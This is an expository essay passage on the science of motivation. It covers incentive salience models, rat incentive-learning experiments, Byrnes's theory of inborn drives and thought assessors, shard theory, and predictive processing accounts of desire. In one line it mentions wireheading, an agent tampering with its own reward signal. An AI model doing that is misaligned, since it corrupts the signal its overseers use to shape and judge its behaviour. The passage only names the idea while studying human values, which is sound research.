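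Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this into equations. They start from temporal-difference learning and add a factor, κ (kappa), for the state of the body or brain. A κ of 1 means that the state is the same as during learning. A higher κ represents something like a stronger appetite, and a κ between 0 and 1 represents something like being full. The model has a multiplicative and an additive form:

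pull = κr + γV(next)

pull = r + log κ + γV(next)

In both forms, κ changes only the immediate reward associated with the cue. The learned values stay the same in memory, so the cue's motivational effect can return to normal when the body's state does.

We can combine everything the rat has learned about the salt lever into a single value. Zhang and colleagues use −1.3 in their simulation, with κ ranging from 0.1 to 5.

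| κ | Multiplicative: −1.3 × κ | Additive: −1.3 + ln κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.26 | −2.91 |
| 1 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| 2 | −2.60 | −0.61 |
| 4 | −5.20 | +0.09 |
| 5 | −6.50 | +0.31 |

Multiplying the lever's negative value by a positive number can never make the lever attractive, and makes it more repellent as the need for salt grows. The additive form makes the value positive once κ exceeds e^1.3, or about 3.7. The logarithm must be natural, because with base 10 the sign would change only at a κ of about 20, far above any value in the simulation.

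The alternative, letting κ be negative in the multiplicative form, would reverse an animal's preferences. Suppose three drinks are worth 3, 2 and 1, and an illness makes them all unpleasant. Multiplying by −1 gives −3, −2 and −1, so the favourite becomes the worst. Subtracting 4 gives −1, −2 and −3, so the favourite is still the least bad, which is closer to what usually happens.

The multiplicative form does better when a cue becomes more attractive without changing sign. Zhang and colleagues describe rats that learned a sequence of two cues followed by sugar. Suppose the sugar is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. The late cue, which comes just before the sugar, is then worth 10, and the early cue is worth 9. If κ rises to 2, the late cue's pull doubles to 20, but the early cue's stays at 9 because sugar doesn't immediately follow it.

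On this interpretation, the experimenters raised κ by giving rats amphetamine, or by giving them repeated large doses of it weeks earlier. Neurons in the ventral pallidum had mostly responded to the early cue, which carries the most information about what is coming. After the drug treatment, their response shifted towards the late cue from its first presentation, while their response to the sugar itself didn't change. This fits the model well if the late cue is the one rats "want" most. The rats poked their noses into the sugar dish much more during the late cue, which supports that assumption.

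The model describes these changes better than it explains them. Nobody has measured κ separately from the behaviour, and if we can set κ only after seeing the rat approach the lever, saying "κ was high" comes close to just restating that the rat approached. The choice between adding and multiplying also depends on whether the cue's value changed sign.

If the additive form added log κ to every cue, the lever that predicted nothing would also have become attractive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each appetite its own κ, which affects only the cues for its own reward. But the rat must then keep track of which lever predicts salt, and a single learned value doesn't contain that information.

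### Knowing what is coming

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, make this objection, although Berridge helped develop the κ model. They give the κ equation only in its multiplicative form, which can't reproduce the salt lever's change of sign by changing the salt's value alone. They treat the κ model as a description of the result and argue that the rats must have used a world model, a learned internal picture of what leads to what.

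A world model stores the fact that the lever leads to salt, separately from how good or bad salt is. When the lever appears, the animal works out what will follow and evaluates it for the body's present state:

value of lever = γ × value of salt in the present state

If salt is worth −1.3 to a rat with enough sodium and +1 to a rat that is low on it, the salt lever's value changes as soon as the rat runs low on sodium. The sugar lever's value stays the same because the rat doesn't lack sugar.

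This world model could be very simple. Pavlov thought that a cue comes to activate some of the brain's sensory responses to the thing it predicts. Pigeons, for example, peck a key differently depending on whether it predicts food or water. Pavlov's idea might also explain why rats gnaw a metal lever that doesn't taste of salt. But the animals still distinguish the cue from the reward. When the arrival of another rat signals food, a hungry rat approaches and grooms the newcomer but doesn't try to eat it.

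A cue can also bring to mind something vaguer than a particular food. Dayan and Berridge give the example of someone who smells cooking in the street and suddenly feels hungry without knowing what the food is. They suggest that long training might blur a prediction of watermelon into a prediction of something juicy and pleasant. An animal might then keep responding to a watermelon cue after watermelon has made it ill. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a world model could explain the result whether the cue's value changes at once (a precise model) or not (a blurred one). Dayan and Berridge propose to distinguish a blurred prediction from a bare learned value by giving the animal relevant information from another source. For example, someone who reads that street food in London is unhygienic may be less tempted by the smell of it there, even if eating it has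 never made them ill.

A full world model may not be necessary. *Reward Bases*, a more recent model, keeps a separate learned value for each type of reward and weights these values by the body's current needs. The salt lever would have a high value for salt and zero for sugar, so a change in the weight on salt would immediately change how strongly the lever attracts the animal. This needs more memory than ordinary temporal-difference learning, but the animal doesn't have to imagine future events.

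Both accounts still have to explain where the +1 comes from. The rats had never found intense saltiness pleasant, so they could not have remembered it as pleasant. Dayan and Berridge suspect that evolution built in the value of salt, perhaps below the cortex, since rats without a cortex can still revalue salt cues when they need sodium. The rats would then have to learn that the lever means salt, but not that salt is good for a body short of sodium.

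### Actions that wait for a taste

Other experiments seem to contradict the salt result. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that rats often have to try a food or drink while in a new bodily state before they change how hard they work for it. The psychologists call this incentive learning.

Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, began by letting 32 rats drink a flavoured solution. Half of the rats tried it when thirsty and half when they had already had plenty of water. All of them then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the solution. Finally, the researchers let half of each group drink as much water as they wanted, and tested all the rats with a lever that no longer delivered anything. These were their average numbers of presses, as a percentage of those in the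 last training session:

| First tried the drink when | Tested thirsty | Tested not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| Not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

Losing their thirst reduced pressing only in rats that had previously tried the drink when they weren't thirsty. The 107 per cent figure wasn't reliably different from the results for the thirsty rats.

In another experiment, 36 rats learned to get one drink by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain. Each rat had tried one of the drinks when it wasn't thirsty. When tested without thirst, the rats performed the action that had earned that drink less than the other action. They had evidently connected each action with its own drink, so the result wasn't just a general loss of interest in the test chamber.

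Dickinson and Dawson had found something similar when hungry rats became thirsty. The rats favoured a lever that had earned sugar solution over one that had earned dry pellets only if they had previously consumed both when thirsty. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* later confirmed that rats kept pressing for food when they were no longer hungry, unless they had already eaten that food when not hungry.

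The same animals can show both patterns. In a 1992 experiment by Balleine, rats pressed a lever and then pushed open a flap to get food. Rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Only the lever pressing depended on whether the rats had eaten the food in the new state.

In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order to get sugar solution. Half the rats pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. The researchers then injected the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, either right after they drank the solution or six hours later. The next day, the rats injected right away performed the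 second action less than the other rats did, but the first action about as much. In another experiment, all the rats became ill after drinking the solution, and some then tasted it again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second.

This may also explain a conflicting result. Robert Rescorla found that rats performed an action less often after its reward had been paired with illness only once, even if they hadn't tasted the reward again. His apparatus had no flap, so pressing the lever was closer to getting the food. When Balleine and colleagues removed the flap from theirs, lever pressing also became directly sensitive to changes in hunger.

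### Two processes or one delay?

Dickinson and Balleine explain the difference with two processes. In a Pavlovian process, a cue predicts an outcome and directly triggers a response such as approach. In an instrumental process, the animal acts because it has learned that the action produces an outcome it values. According to *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, bodily states affect the Pavlovian process without prior experience, but affect the instrumental process only through incentive learning. The salt lever worked through the Pavlovian process, since nothing the rats did produced the salt. Opening the flap may also be largely a Pavlovian approach to food.

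Steven Byrnes suggests in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* that the results depend on how soon the outcome comes. The salt lever appeared for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as the lever withdrew. A rat that pressed a lever for food still had to walk to the flap and open it. If the prediction that reaches the brain's inborn circuits fades within seconds, hunger or thirst could affect the last action before the outcome but not the earlier one. This explains the two-action experiments without requiring the rat's brain to sort actions into psychologists' categories.

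Dayan and Berridge also discuss the possibility that a rat's world model does supply the new value, but with low confidence. An older habit then controls lever pressing until the rat tastes the outcome and becomes more certain.

Experiments that block dopamine give some support to the idea of two processes. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues found that a dopamine-blocking drug stopped a cue from increasing either approach or lever pressing. But incentive learning seems to proceed normally under such a drug. A difference in delay alone wouldn't predict this, though Byrnes could answer that immediate and distant predictions use different circuits. An experimenter could separate the explanations by varying the delay between a purely Pavlovian cue and the salt it predicts. If rats short of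 sodium still approached the cue at once when the salt was due half a minute later, timing would be a much less likely explanation.

### When hunger and preference disagree

These results are examples of Butterfill's interface problem, because an animal may need both hunger and a learned preference to reach a single goal. The full rat that presses for food and then leaves the flap closed has the preference but not the hunger. Hunger and preference usually agree well enough for animals to get fed, and that agreement needs explaining if neither simply controls the other.

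*Interface Problems and the Role of Experience* builds on an answer from Dickinson and Balleine. Hunger changes how an animal's body responds to food, and the animal feels these responses as pleasant or unpleasant, which then changes its preferences. A full rat that eats a pellet finds it less enjoyable than usual, and from then on it values pellets less when it is full.

This fits the lever experiments well, but it can't explain how the salt lever first became attractive. Those rats hadn't tasted salt in their new state, so they had no experience of enjoying it. Their "liking" reactions to the lever don't explain the attraction either, because the rats approached within seconds of seeing the lever and most of the reactions came later, near the end of its appearance.

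The proposal also seems inefficient, because an animal could waste effort or go without something it needs until it happens to have the right experience. Butterfill replies that a loose connection between needs and preferences has advantages. Hunger keeps an animal from starving, while learned preferences let people accept chemotherapy or refuse opiates. Dickinson and Balleine write that learning frees goal-directed actions from "the tyranny of primary motivation".

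This reasonably explains why a loose connection might be useful, but it doesn't show that animals need to taste a food again to get the benefit. A rat could in principle work out that food is less valuable when it is full, without tasting it again, and still be free to act against its hunger. People experience the drawback of a looser connection when they buy too much at a bakery while hungry, or go in out of habit after lunch and find at the counter that nothing appeals.

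## How can inborn drives attach to things an agent has to learn about?

A rat that runs short of sodium has to learn that a lever signals salt, but the value it places on salt seems to be inherited. It is harder to explain why people value money, friendship and fairness. Genes can build a connection from sweetness on the tongue to a reward signal because the nerves for taste develop in much the same place in everyone. But people have to learn what money is, and the brain stores the concept in whichever connections between cells happened to change as they learned. Genes can't specify a connection to those cells because no one can predict which cells they will be.

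In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes illustrates the problem with an acquaintance called Rita, whose remark about politics hurts because it implies she thinks you are stupid. To be hurt by it, you have to understand grammar, politics, Rita and the way people hint at things, all of which you learned. Saying that you also learned to find such remarks unpleasant doesn't explain much, because learning needs a signal that marks the remark as bad, and something in the brain has to produce that signal.

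### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. One, the learning subsystem, includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume. According to *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, its output is useless to the animal at first and improves with experience, like that of an artificial neural network that starts with random settings. Genes still supply much of the subsystem, including its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and how fast each area learns, but not the content it learns.

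The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains inborn circuits, such as those for hunger and escape, and works from birth. Experience can adjust these circuits only in limited ways. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive if it keeps winning fights, but this adjustment requires little more than a running count of wins.

Each subsystem processes the senses separately. In a mouse, genes can connect the superior colliculus's inborn detector for an expanding dark shape to the circuit for running away. The visual cortex might also learn to recognise the shape, but genes can't connect the cells that will represent it there to that circuit. But the steering subsystem has no representation of debt, soy sauce or anything else an animal has to learn about.

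### How the thought of a restaurant makes your mouth water

Byrnes proposes that the two subsystems communicate through *thought assessors*, small learning circuits mostly in the striatum and amygdala. There may be hundreds or thousands of them. Each takes in activity from across the cortex and learns to predict one signal in the steering subsystem a fraction of a second before it occurs. Different assessors might predict salivation, goosebumps and crying.

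Suppose the salivation predictor adds up the weights of whichever concepts are active. After each mistake, it corrects half the error and divides the correction equally among those concepts. On your first visit to a dumpling restaurant, you are thinking about eating there, about dumplings and about the rain, and all three concepts have a weight of 0. The food arrives, you salivate with a strength of 0.9, and each weight rises to 0.15. The second time, it isn't raining. The other two concepts predict 0.3, so the error is 0.6 and both weights rise to 0.3. Now, just thinking about eating dumplings there produces a prediction of 0.6. The next time you walk in the rain without eating, the weight on rain falls to 0.075.

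In this example, the genes have to specify only that food in the mouth produces saliva. Learning finds the concepts that go with it.

The prediction can then produce the saliva. In *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, Byrnes explains this with digestive enzymes, but saliva could work the same way. Inborn circuitry normally passes the predictor's output straight to the body. It overrides the predictor when there is food but not enough enzyme, or when the body has been making enzymes for a long time and no food has come. Only these overrides correct the predictor, so they keep its predictions tied to real meals.

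Food may arrive half an hour after you decide to go out, well beyond a predictor's range. Byrnes proposes that the idea of the goal stays active in the meantime. Someone who is cold thinks of a warm sweater, spends thirty seconds going upstairs, and puts it on. What they see changes along the way, but they are still thinking about the sweater when it warms them, so the brain can connect the warmth directly to that thought. In the temporal-difference example, by contrast, value moved back from the food to the light one step at a time.

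You can salivate at the thought of a restaurant without wanting to go. One of the thought assessors predicts the valence of the thought as a whole. The steering subsystem combines this prediction with the others and with signals about hunger and pain. If the resulting valence is high, the thought stays in mind, leads to further thoughts such as where you left your coat, and begins to control your movements. If it is low, another thought replaces it. Carruthers also thinks people choose by evaluating imagined outcomes, but Byrnes says more about how the evaluation could be trained.

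The salt lever fits this account well. The rats' valence predictor had learned that the lever was bad, while another predictor had learned that it predicted a taste of salt. When the rats were short of sodium, inborn circuitry could combine that prediction with signals of the shortage and override the bad valence.

But a predictor can learn to predict only signals that the steering subsystem already produces. Food in the mouth triggers such a signal. It is much harder to see what signal could train a predictor for something like deception.

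### Wanting a friend to be happy

Social drives have the same difficulty, because no nerve reports whether a friend is happy. In the May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that the brain gets around this by using what it has learned about its own feelings. Suppose your friend Zoe comes in smiling:

1. Earlier in life, a predictor learned which of your concepts goes with the inborn signal for pleasure. It learns only while you are paying attention to how your own body feels.
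2. You also learned that pleasure and smiling go together.
3. When Zoe appears, inborn detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people trigger a "social attention reflex". This turns your attention to her and, for a fraction of a second, away from your own body.
4. Her smile activates your concept of pleasure, and the predictor responds as it would to your own.
5. The reflex also opens a gate that lets this response through to a circuit for other people's feelings.
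6. If a further signal marks Zoe as a friend, her pleasure has positive valence for you. If it marks her as an enemy, the valence is negative. The effect is larger when dealing with her feels important, as it might with a boss.

If the predictor kept learning while you watched other people, it would gradually stop responding to them, because their pleasure often comes without any of your own. Restricting when it learns prevents this.

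Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want to be liked. It responds most strongly when someone speaks to you or catches your eye, which is when they are probably thinking about you. If they are pleased then, they are often pleased with you. The circuit therefore rewards you for being liked, although nothing in it represents what other people think of you. Byrnes adds that his nine-year-old son longed to impress his parents but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him.

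This is an ingenious account of how a simple circuit could produce a complicated desire. If it is right, someone who barely reacts to people in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact should care more about being liked than about how others are doing. Byrnes guesses that extraverts and thrill-seekers tend to be like this, but hasn't checked.

The account also implies that social instincts can't respond directly to what other people see or think, only to what they seem to feel. For example, the steering subsystem can't use the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone. Money can acquire valence from what it buys, so it doesn't need its own circuit. Byrnes also traces the sense of fairness to social instincts, but he hasn't worked out a circuit for it in the same detail.

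### Turner's argument from inaccessibility

Alex Turner (2022), then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, starts from the same difficulty in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. Suppose you want to build an AI that values trees. It will probably learn a concept of trees, but before training you can't write code that finds this concept inside the network and counts the trees. Turner argues that, for the same reason, genes can't specify a brain circuit that detects thoughts about death and triggers fear, or one that detects thoughts about family, cheating on a partner or another person's status. They could specify a detector for cute faces, because the nerve cells leading from the eye are in predictable places.

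Most people might also store their concept of a person in roughly the same position relative to the brain areas that recognise edges and shapes, and an inborn circuit could find the concept by checking that position. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently, so the circuit would miss their concept of a person, yet they still care about others. Turner concludes that either no such circuit exists or it isn't an important reason why people care.

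This is a good argument against finding concepts by position, but genes could also find them by example. In principle, they could encode rough descriptions of ten trees and connect a drive to whichever cells in the developed brain respond most to those descriptions. Thought assessors do something similar, with inborn reactions supplying the examples. Turner thought evolution might have found such a method, but put the chance that genes reach several interesting kinds of thought at 4 per cent. He later raised this to 8 per cent and then lowered it to 3.

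One reviewer of the essay objected that evolution had already connected newer brain areas to older circuits through signals from the body. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off a physical fear response. Turner expected some of this, but asked for evidence that genes can specify connections to abstract concepts. The example shows that a learned thought can trigger an inborn reaction, which Turner can accept, but it doesn't show that genes specified the connection.

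### Many wants from simple rewards

Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory to explain where human values come from if genes don't specify them. A shard is an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from Turner's research centre, gives the example of a friend's smile, which triggers a reward when a person sees it. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, so similar thoughts have more influence in similar situations. After many such rewards, the person has something like a friendship shard that no gene specified.

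On this view, what people want depends on the situation they are in, not on a single list of goals that they consult everywhere. Someone who has often enjoyed bread on the way home might want it when they turn into that street, and not think of it at the weekend. This explains new wants reasonably well, and it also explains why a want might appear in one place and not another. But the theory assumes that a smile is rewarding, so it still needs an inborn starting point.

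Byrnes and Turner mostly agree on this. Both think that genes can't directly locate learned concepts, and that fairly simple inborn rewards shape a much larger set of learned wants. By one estimate, in a comment on *The heritability of human values*, describing the inborn reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

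Turner and Byrnes disagree about how specialised the inborn part is. Turner prefers explanations of caring about others that don't require an elaborate workaround, whereas Byrnes thinks evolution built dedicated circuits for reading and responding to other people's feelings. Byrnes doubts that inborn responses to particular facial expressions are the main basis of social instincts, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. A shard theorist could answer that a laugh or a warm voice rewards a blind child just as well as a smile rewards a sighted one. That is plausible, but it requires adding an inborn detector for each sign of happiness. In Byrnes's account, anything a child has learned to associate with happiness can activate the same concept.

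*The heritability of human values* criticises shard theory using behaviour genetics, which studies how far genes explain differences between people. But values could still run in families for genetic reasons even if genes can't specify them. For example, genes could make one person's reward for company stronger than another's, and experience would then turn this into a difference in how much they value friendship. Heritability shows that genes matter to values, which is consistent with both theories.

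### Does anyone want a state of the world?

Luke Muehlhauser raised a more general doubt about whether people want things in the world at all. In a windowless room, about 10¹⁷ photons a second reach you from each square centimetre of another person's blue jeans. In sunlight, the number is about 10²³, a million times as many, but after a minute outside the jeans look the same. Cells in the eye signal brightness relative to the surroundings and discard the absolute level. Some brain areas also seem to represent value relative to a reference point. If the brain assigns value only to stimuli as it senses them, it is unclear how anyone could want the world itself to be a certain way.

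Choices can also depend on a reference point. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72 per cent of people chose a programme when told that it would save 200 of 600 people. Only 22 per cent of another group chose the same programme when told that 400 would die.

The evidence from the senses is less troubling than it looks, because people care about things no sense organ detects, such as whether they have $2 or $2,000,000 in the bank. Muehlhauser accepted this, but said it was what needed explaining. Thought assessors offer an explanation, because they take in concepts as well as sensations. The thought of having paid off a debt can acquire valence in the same way as the thought of dumplings. A photographer can even read the absolute brightness of a room from a light meter and want it to be higher.

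Byrnes's compassion circuit responds to the belief that Zoe is happy, so it is harder to say whether someone with the circuit wants her to be happy or only wants to believe that she is. But Byrnes argues that people can't simply choose the more pleasant belief, because the cortex learns its world model by predicting sensory input, not by seeking reward. So the usual way to come to believe that Zoe is happy is to help make her happy.

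There is another way, which is to stop thinking about her. People do sometimes avoid a friend who is always miserable, and Byrnes acknowledges that his theory has to explain why they don't do so more often. So the circuit gives people a desire that is roughly about the world, but with a loophole. (Wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal, is a more extreme version.)

Framing remains a problem for Byrnes's account, which doesn't guarantee that two thoughts about the same outcome have the same valence. If 600 people are at risk, "200 people live" and "400 people die" describe the same outcome, but they are different thoughts. People may want an outcome only when it is described in a certain way.

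### How much of the cortex starts out empty?

If genes put useful concepts into the cortex before birth, inborn drives could connect to some of them directly. According to Byrnes's survey of opinion in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, many evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, would probably say that genes do this. Others compare evolution to the pretraining of an AI model, which would give the cortex useful abilities from the start. Byrnes disagrees, and he counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and many researchers who build computer models of the brain on his side.

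Newborns should provide the best evidence, since on Byrnes's view any useful behaviour they haven't learned must come from their brainstem and hypothalamus. In a 2023 review that supports this view, Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argue that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and that it gains this control over the first year and beyond. But the cortex might still contain inborn concepts before it can control movement.

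Experiments on babies are also hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, because babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, a baby has been awake for about 4 million seconds and could have learned a great deal.

Byrnes's other main argument is that the cortex looks fairly similar throughout, even though different parts handle vision, language and planning. A single learning method applied to different inputs would explain this similarity. The argument is reasonable, but the cortex also varies in its layers, cell shapes and wiring, and researchers disagree about how much these differences matter.

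The central difficulty remains whichever side of this dispute is right. Turner points out that values could be inaccessible to genes even if the cortex doesn't learn entirely from scratch. An inborn concept of a face might make friendship easier to explain, but people still have to learn what a mortgage is.

### Evidence for the circuits

The broad division of the brain has more support than the circuits Byrnes proposes within it. An essay in the magazine Asterisk is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". It cites a 2023 study which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had put many specific instructions there and left the cortex to learn. But these areas also control breathing, temperature and other bodily functions, which could require many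 cell types whether or not the areas train the cortex.

Fruit flies provide closer evidence for many separate training signals. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a brain structure used for learning. Young songbirds show that a reward can depend on something learned. They memorise an older bird's song, and their dopamine neurons then respond according to how closely each note they sing matches it. These responses weaken when a male sings to a potential mate. Evolution could not have specified the song each bird memorises, so some inborn process must be using that memory to produce reward. This makes Byrnes's general idea more credible, though it doesn't show that people read each other's feelings the same way.

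Evidence for the compassion circuit is much weaker. *Social drives 1*, a follow-up by Byrnes, still describes the circuit's neuron groups as hypothesised, and he doesn't know exactly where the signal for friend or enemy would be. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only if they are on friendly terms with it. Byrnes thinks this is compatible with his circuit but says a simpler explanation could be that rats find the happy squeaks of other rats rewarding. Researchers could look for the social attention reflex by finding the cells that detect faces and then studying each group of cells those cells connect to.

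Byrnes also discusses a story by the therapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear stopped. After about fifteen minutes of terror, the fear suddenly disappeared and didn't come back. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem overrode the fear because nothing was happening, and that this retrained the predictor. The story is consistent with his explanation, but almost any theory of learning allows fear to fade when no harm follows, and Byrnes describes his reading as speculation on top of speculation.

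### What happens when concepts change?

A predictor that has learned to respond to certain activity in the cortex could become inaccurate if the cortex later represents the same thing differently. The salivation predictor would correct itself, since every meal retrains it. The pleasure predictor could also adjust, because people notice their own feelings throughout life.

Drives that stop learning are more vulnerable to changes in how the brain represents things. Goslings become attached to a large object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, usually their mother but sometimes a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a predictor learns the object's appearance during these hours and then never changes. If the gosling's visual system later represented its mother with different cells, the predictor would no longer respond to her. Byrnes thinks representations must be fairly stable after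 early childhood, because adults can recall events from decades ago. That is some evidence about people, but goslings fix their attachment on their first day, when the visual system has had very little time to learn.

Predictors could also attach a reaction to the wrong concept. If a spider drops onto an exercise bike in a dark basement, it isn't obvious why you would learn to fear spiders rather than exercise bikes. Byrnes accepts that you would become very slightly afraid of exercise bikes. The fear might be too weak to notice, and it would fade after you saw a few bikes without spiders, but it would grow if spiders kept jumping out of them.

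## Could action be explained without desires or motives?

Byrnes assumes that people have inborn drives and asks how these drives become attached to learned concepts. Other theorists doubt that explaining action requires so many kinds of mental state. Some supporters of predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input, want to explain action without desires. The psychologists Kou Murayama and Hayley Jach deny that broad motives, such as a need for competence, initiate behaviour. Amitai Shenhav thinks that people can act without first selecting a goal. If any of them is right, the bridge problem gets smaller, because a solution doesn't have to explain how perception produces the desire, motive or goal that their account leaves out.

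### Acting to make a prediction come true

According to predictive processing, the brain uses a model of the world to predict its next sensory input, then compares the prediction with the input it receives. The difference is a prediction error. In temporal-difference learning the error concerns reward, but here it concerns sensory input of any kind. The brain can reduce the error by correcting its model or by acting in a way that changes the input.

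Raising an arm is an example of the second method. The brain predicts the signals it would get from the muscles and joints if the arm were already up. The arm is still down, so the prediction is wrong, and reflexes contract the muscles until the prediction is right. On this view, the brain doesn't need a separate desire to raise the arm.

Whether the brain corrects its model or moves the body depends on how reliable it takes the prediction and the sensory signal to be, which is called their precision. Suppose the brain predicts a body temperature of 37°C and the senses signal 35°C. If the prediction has nine times the precision of the signal, the brain's new estimate is (9 × 37 + 35) / 10, or 36.8°C. Most of the error remains, and the person has to remove it by shivering or finding a coat. If the signal has nine times the precision of the prediction, the estimate falls to 35.2°C and little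 error is left to act on. So the more precise a prediction is relative to the signal, the more it works like Anscombe's shopping list rather than the detective's notes.

Critics reply with the dark room problem. In a dark, silent room, an agent could predict darkness and silence and be right every time. If all it does is reduce prediction error, it should find such a room and stay there, which people and animals don't do.

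The usual defence gives the agent optimistic priors, which are expectations, held before any evidence, of things that are good for the agent, such as a full stomach. These expectations are so precise that evidence doesn't change them. When an agent in the dark room gets hungry, its stomach no longer matches the prediction, and it can remove the error only by leaving to eat. The hungry passer-by would go into the bakery for the same reason.

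This gets the agent out of the room, but it makes learning what to pursue much harder. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum discuss an objection by the philosopher Colin Klein. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" has to resist evidence, because otherwise someone who had gone thirsty for hours could conclude that they don't drink when thirsty. Yet the prediction has to change when they learn that the water is contaminated. We could build in an exception for contaminated water, but the agent would need countless others, many for situations it has never met. A Humean can explain the change more simply by saying that the person stops wanting that water while their other beliefs stay the same.

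Pessimists are another difficulty for a theory that contains only predictions. Most people who expect to fail an exam still want to pass, so the theory needs some way to distinguish expecting an outcome from wanting it. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, an essay that builds a model of human motives on predictive processing, suggests that someone who strongly predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that bring them about. People do sometimes defeat themselves like this.

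Andy Clark, a philosopher who defends predictive processing, proposes that a desire is a prediction of what we would observe if we acted in a certain way, and that its precision determines how strongly it moves us. This distinguishes the exam candidate's hope from the forecast, but it leaves precision to explain nearly everything. Something must raise the precision of the prediction "I am eating bread" when a person is hungry and lower it after lunch. If the person chooses which predictions to make precise, the theory assumes the motivation it was supposed to explain.

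### Preferences as expected observations

In 2015, Karl Friston and colleagues introduced a version of the theory in which the agent compares possible courses of action, or policies. It gives each policy a score called its expected free energy, and the lower the score, the more likely the agent is to choose that policy:

expected free energy = expected ambiguity + risk

Expected ambiguity measures how unreliably the agent's observations would indicate the true state of things. Suppose a bakery window is so steamed up that you have an even chance of thinking you see a loaf, whether the shelves are full or empty. Looking through it has an ambiguity of ln 2, or about 0.69, while looking through a perfectly clear window has an ambiguity of 0. Other things being equal, the agent chooses the clear window, which is a simple form of curiosity.

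Risk measures how far the outcomes that the agent predicts are from the outcomes it prefers:

risk = Σ q ln(q/p)

Here *q* is the probability of an outcome if the agent follows the policy, and *p* is the probability of that outcome under the agent's preferences. Preferences in this theory therefore take the form of expected observations. Someone who badly wants bread has a high *p* for tasting bread, whatever they know about the nearest bakery.

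Suppose going into the bakery leads to tasting bread with probability 0.8, and walking on never does. Ambiguity is zero for both policies, because people can tell whether they are tasting bread. Under the usual rule, the probability of choosing a policy is proportional to e raised to the power of minus its expected free energy.

| Passer-by | Preferred probability of tasting bread | Risk of going in | Risk of walking on | Chance of going in |
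|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 0.9 | 0.04 | 2.30 | 91% |
| Full | 0.1 | 1.36 | 0.11 | 22% |

Both people make the same forecasts, but they act differently because they have different preferences, shown by the numbers in the second column. Such preferences also solve the dark room problem, since staying in the room has a high risk for an agent that prefers to observe food. An agent that preferred to observe darkness would stay.

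Junker and colleagues argue that preferred outcomes are desires under another name. The agent judges policies by them, as a Humean agent judges actions by what it wants. It also stores them separately from its beliefs. Standard versions of the model have separate tables for what the agent should observe in each state, how its actions change the state, and what it prefers to observe. Imagine an agent that prefers to see red and explores an entirely blue world. It learns to expect blue everywhere, but it still prefers red. It can therefore believe one thing and want another, which critics said a purely predictive mind couldn't do.

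Friston and colleagues call preferences "prior beliefs", so one could object that the theory still contains only beliefs. Junker and colleagues answer that a belief in this mathematics is just a probability distribution, which can have either direction of fit depending on how the agent uses it. This seems right, because the hungry passer-by's 0.9 can't be a forecast when they forecast no chance of tasting bread if they walk on.

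The theory could more plausibly do without desires if the agent learned its preferences the way it learns its beliefs. Noor Sajid and colleagues built simulated agents that do this by coming to prefer whatever they observe most often. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, keeps a tally of its meals, and happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else. It then orders spaghetti more often, which adds to the tally, until it concludes that it is the sort of creature that enjoys spaghetti. In Sajid's simulations, agents that ran into obstacles more often than they reached the goal learned to seek out obstacles.

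People can tell after one mouthful that they dislike a dish, even one they have been served many times. Learning what to prefer therefore seems to need a signal of how good an outcome is, not just how common it is. Predictive processing could borrow such a signal from reinforcement learning, but like every other theory, it would then have to explain why some things produce the signal.

Some of Friston's supporters think a more general argument rules out desires anyway. According to the free energy principle, anything that holds itself together over time will behave as if it were minimising free energy, and they conclude that goals and rewards don't really exist. But Junker and colleagues point out that the principle may only be a way of describing such things. If so, it applies to rocks and drops of oil as well as people, and it doesn't settle whether the mechanism inside people includes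 desires.

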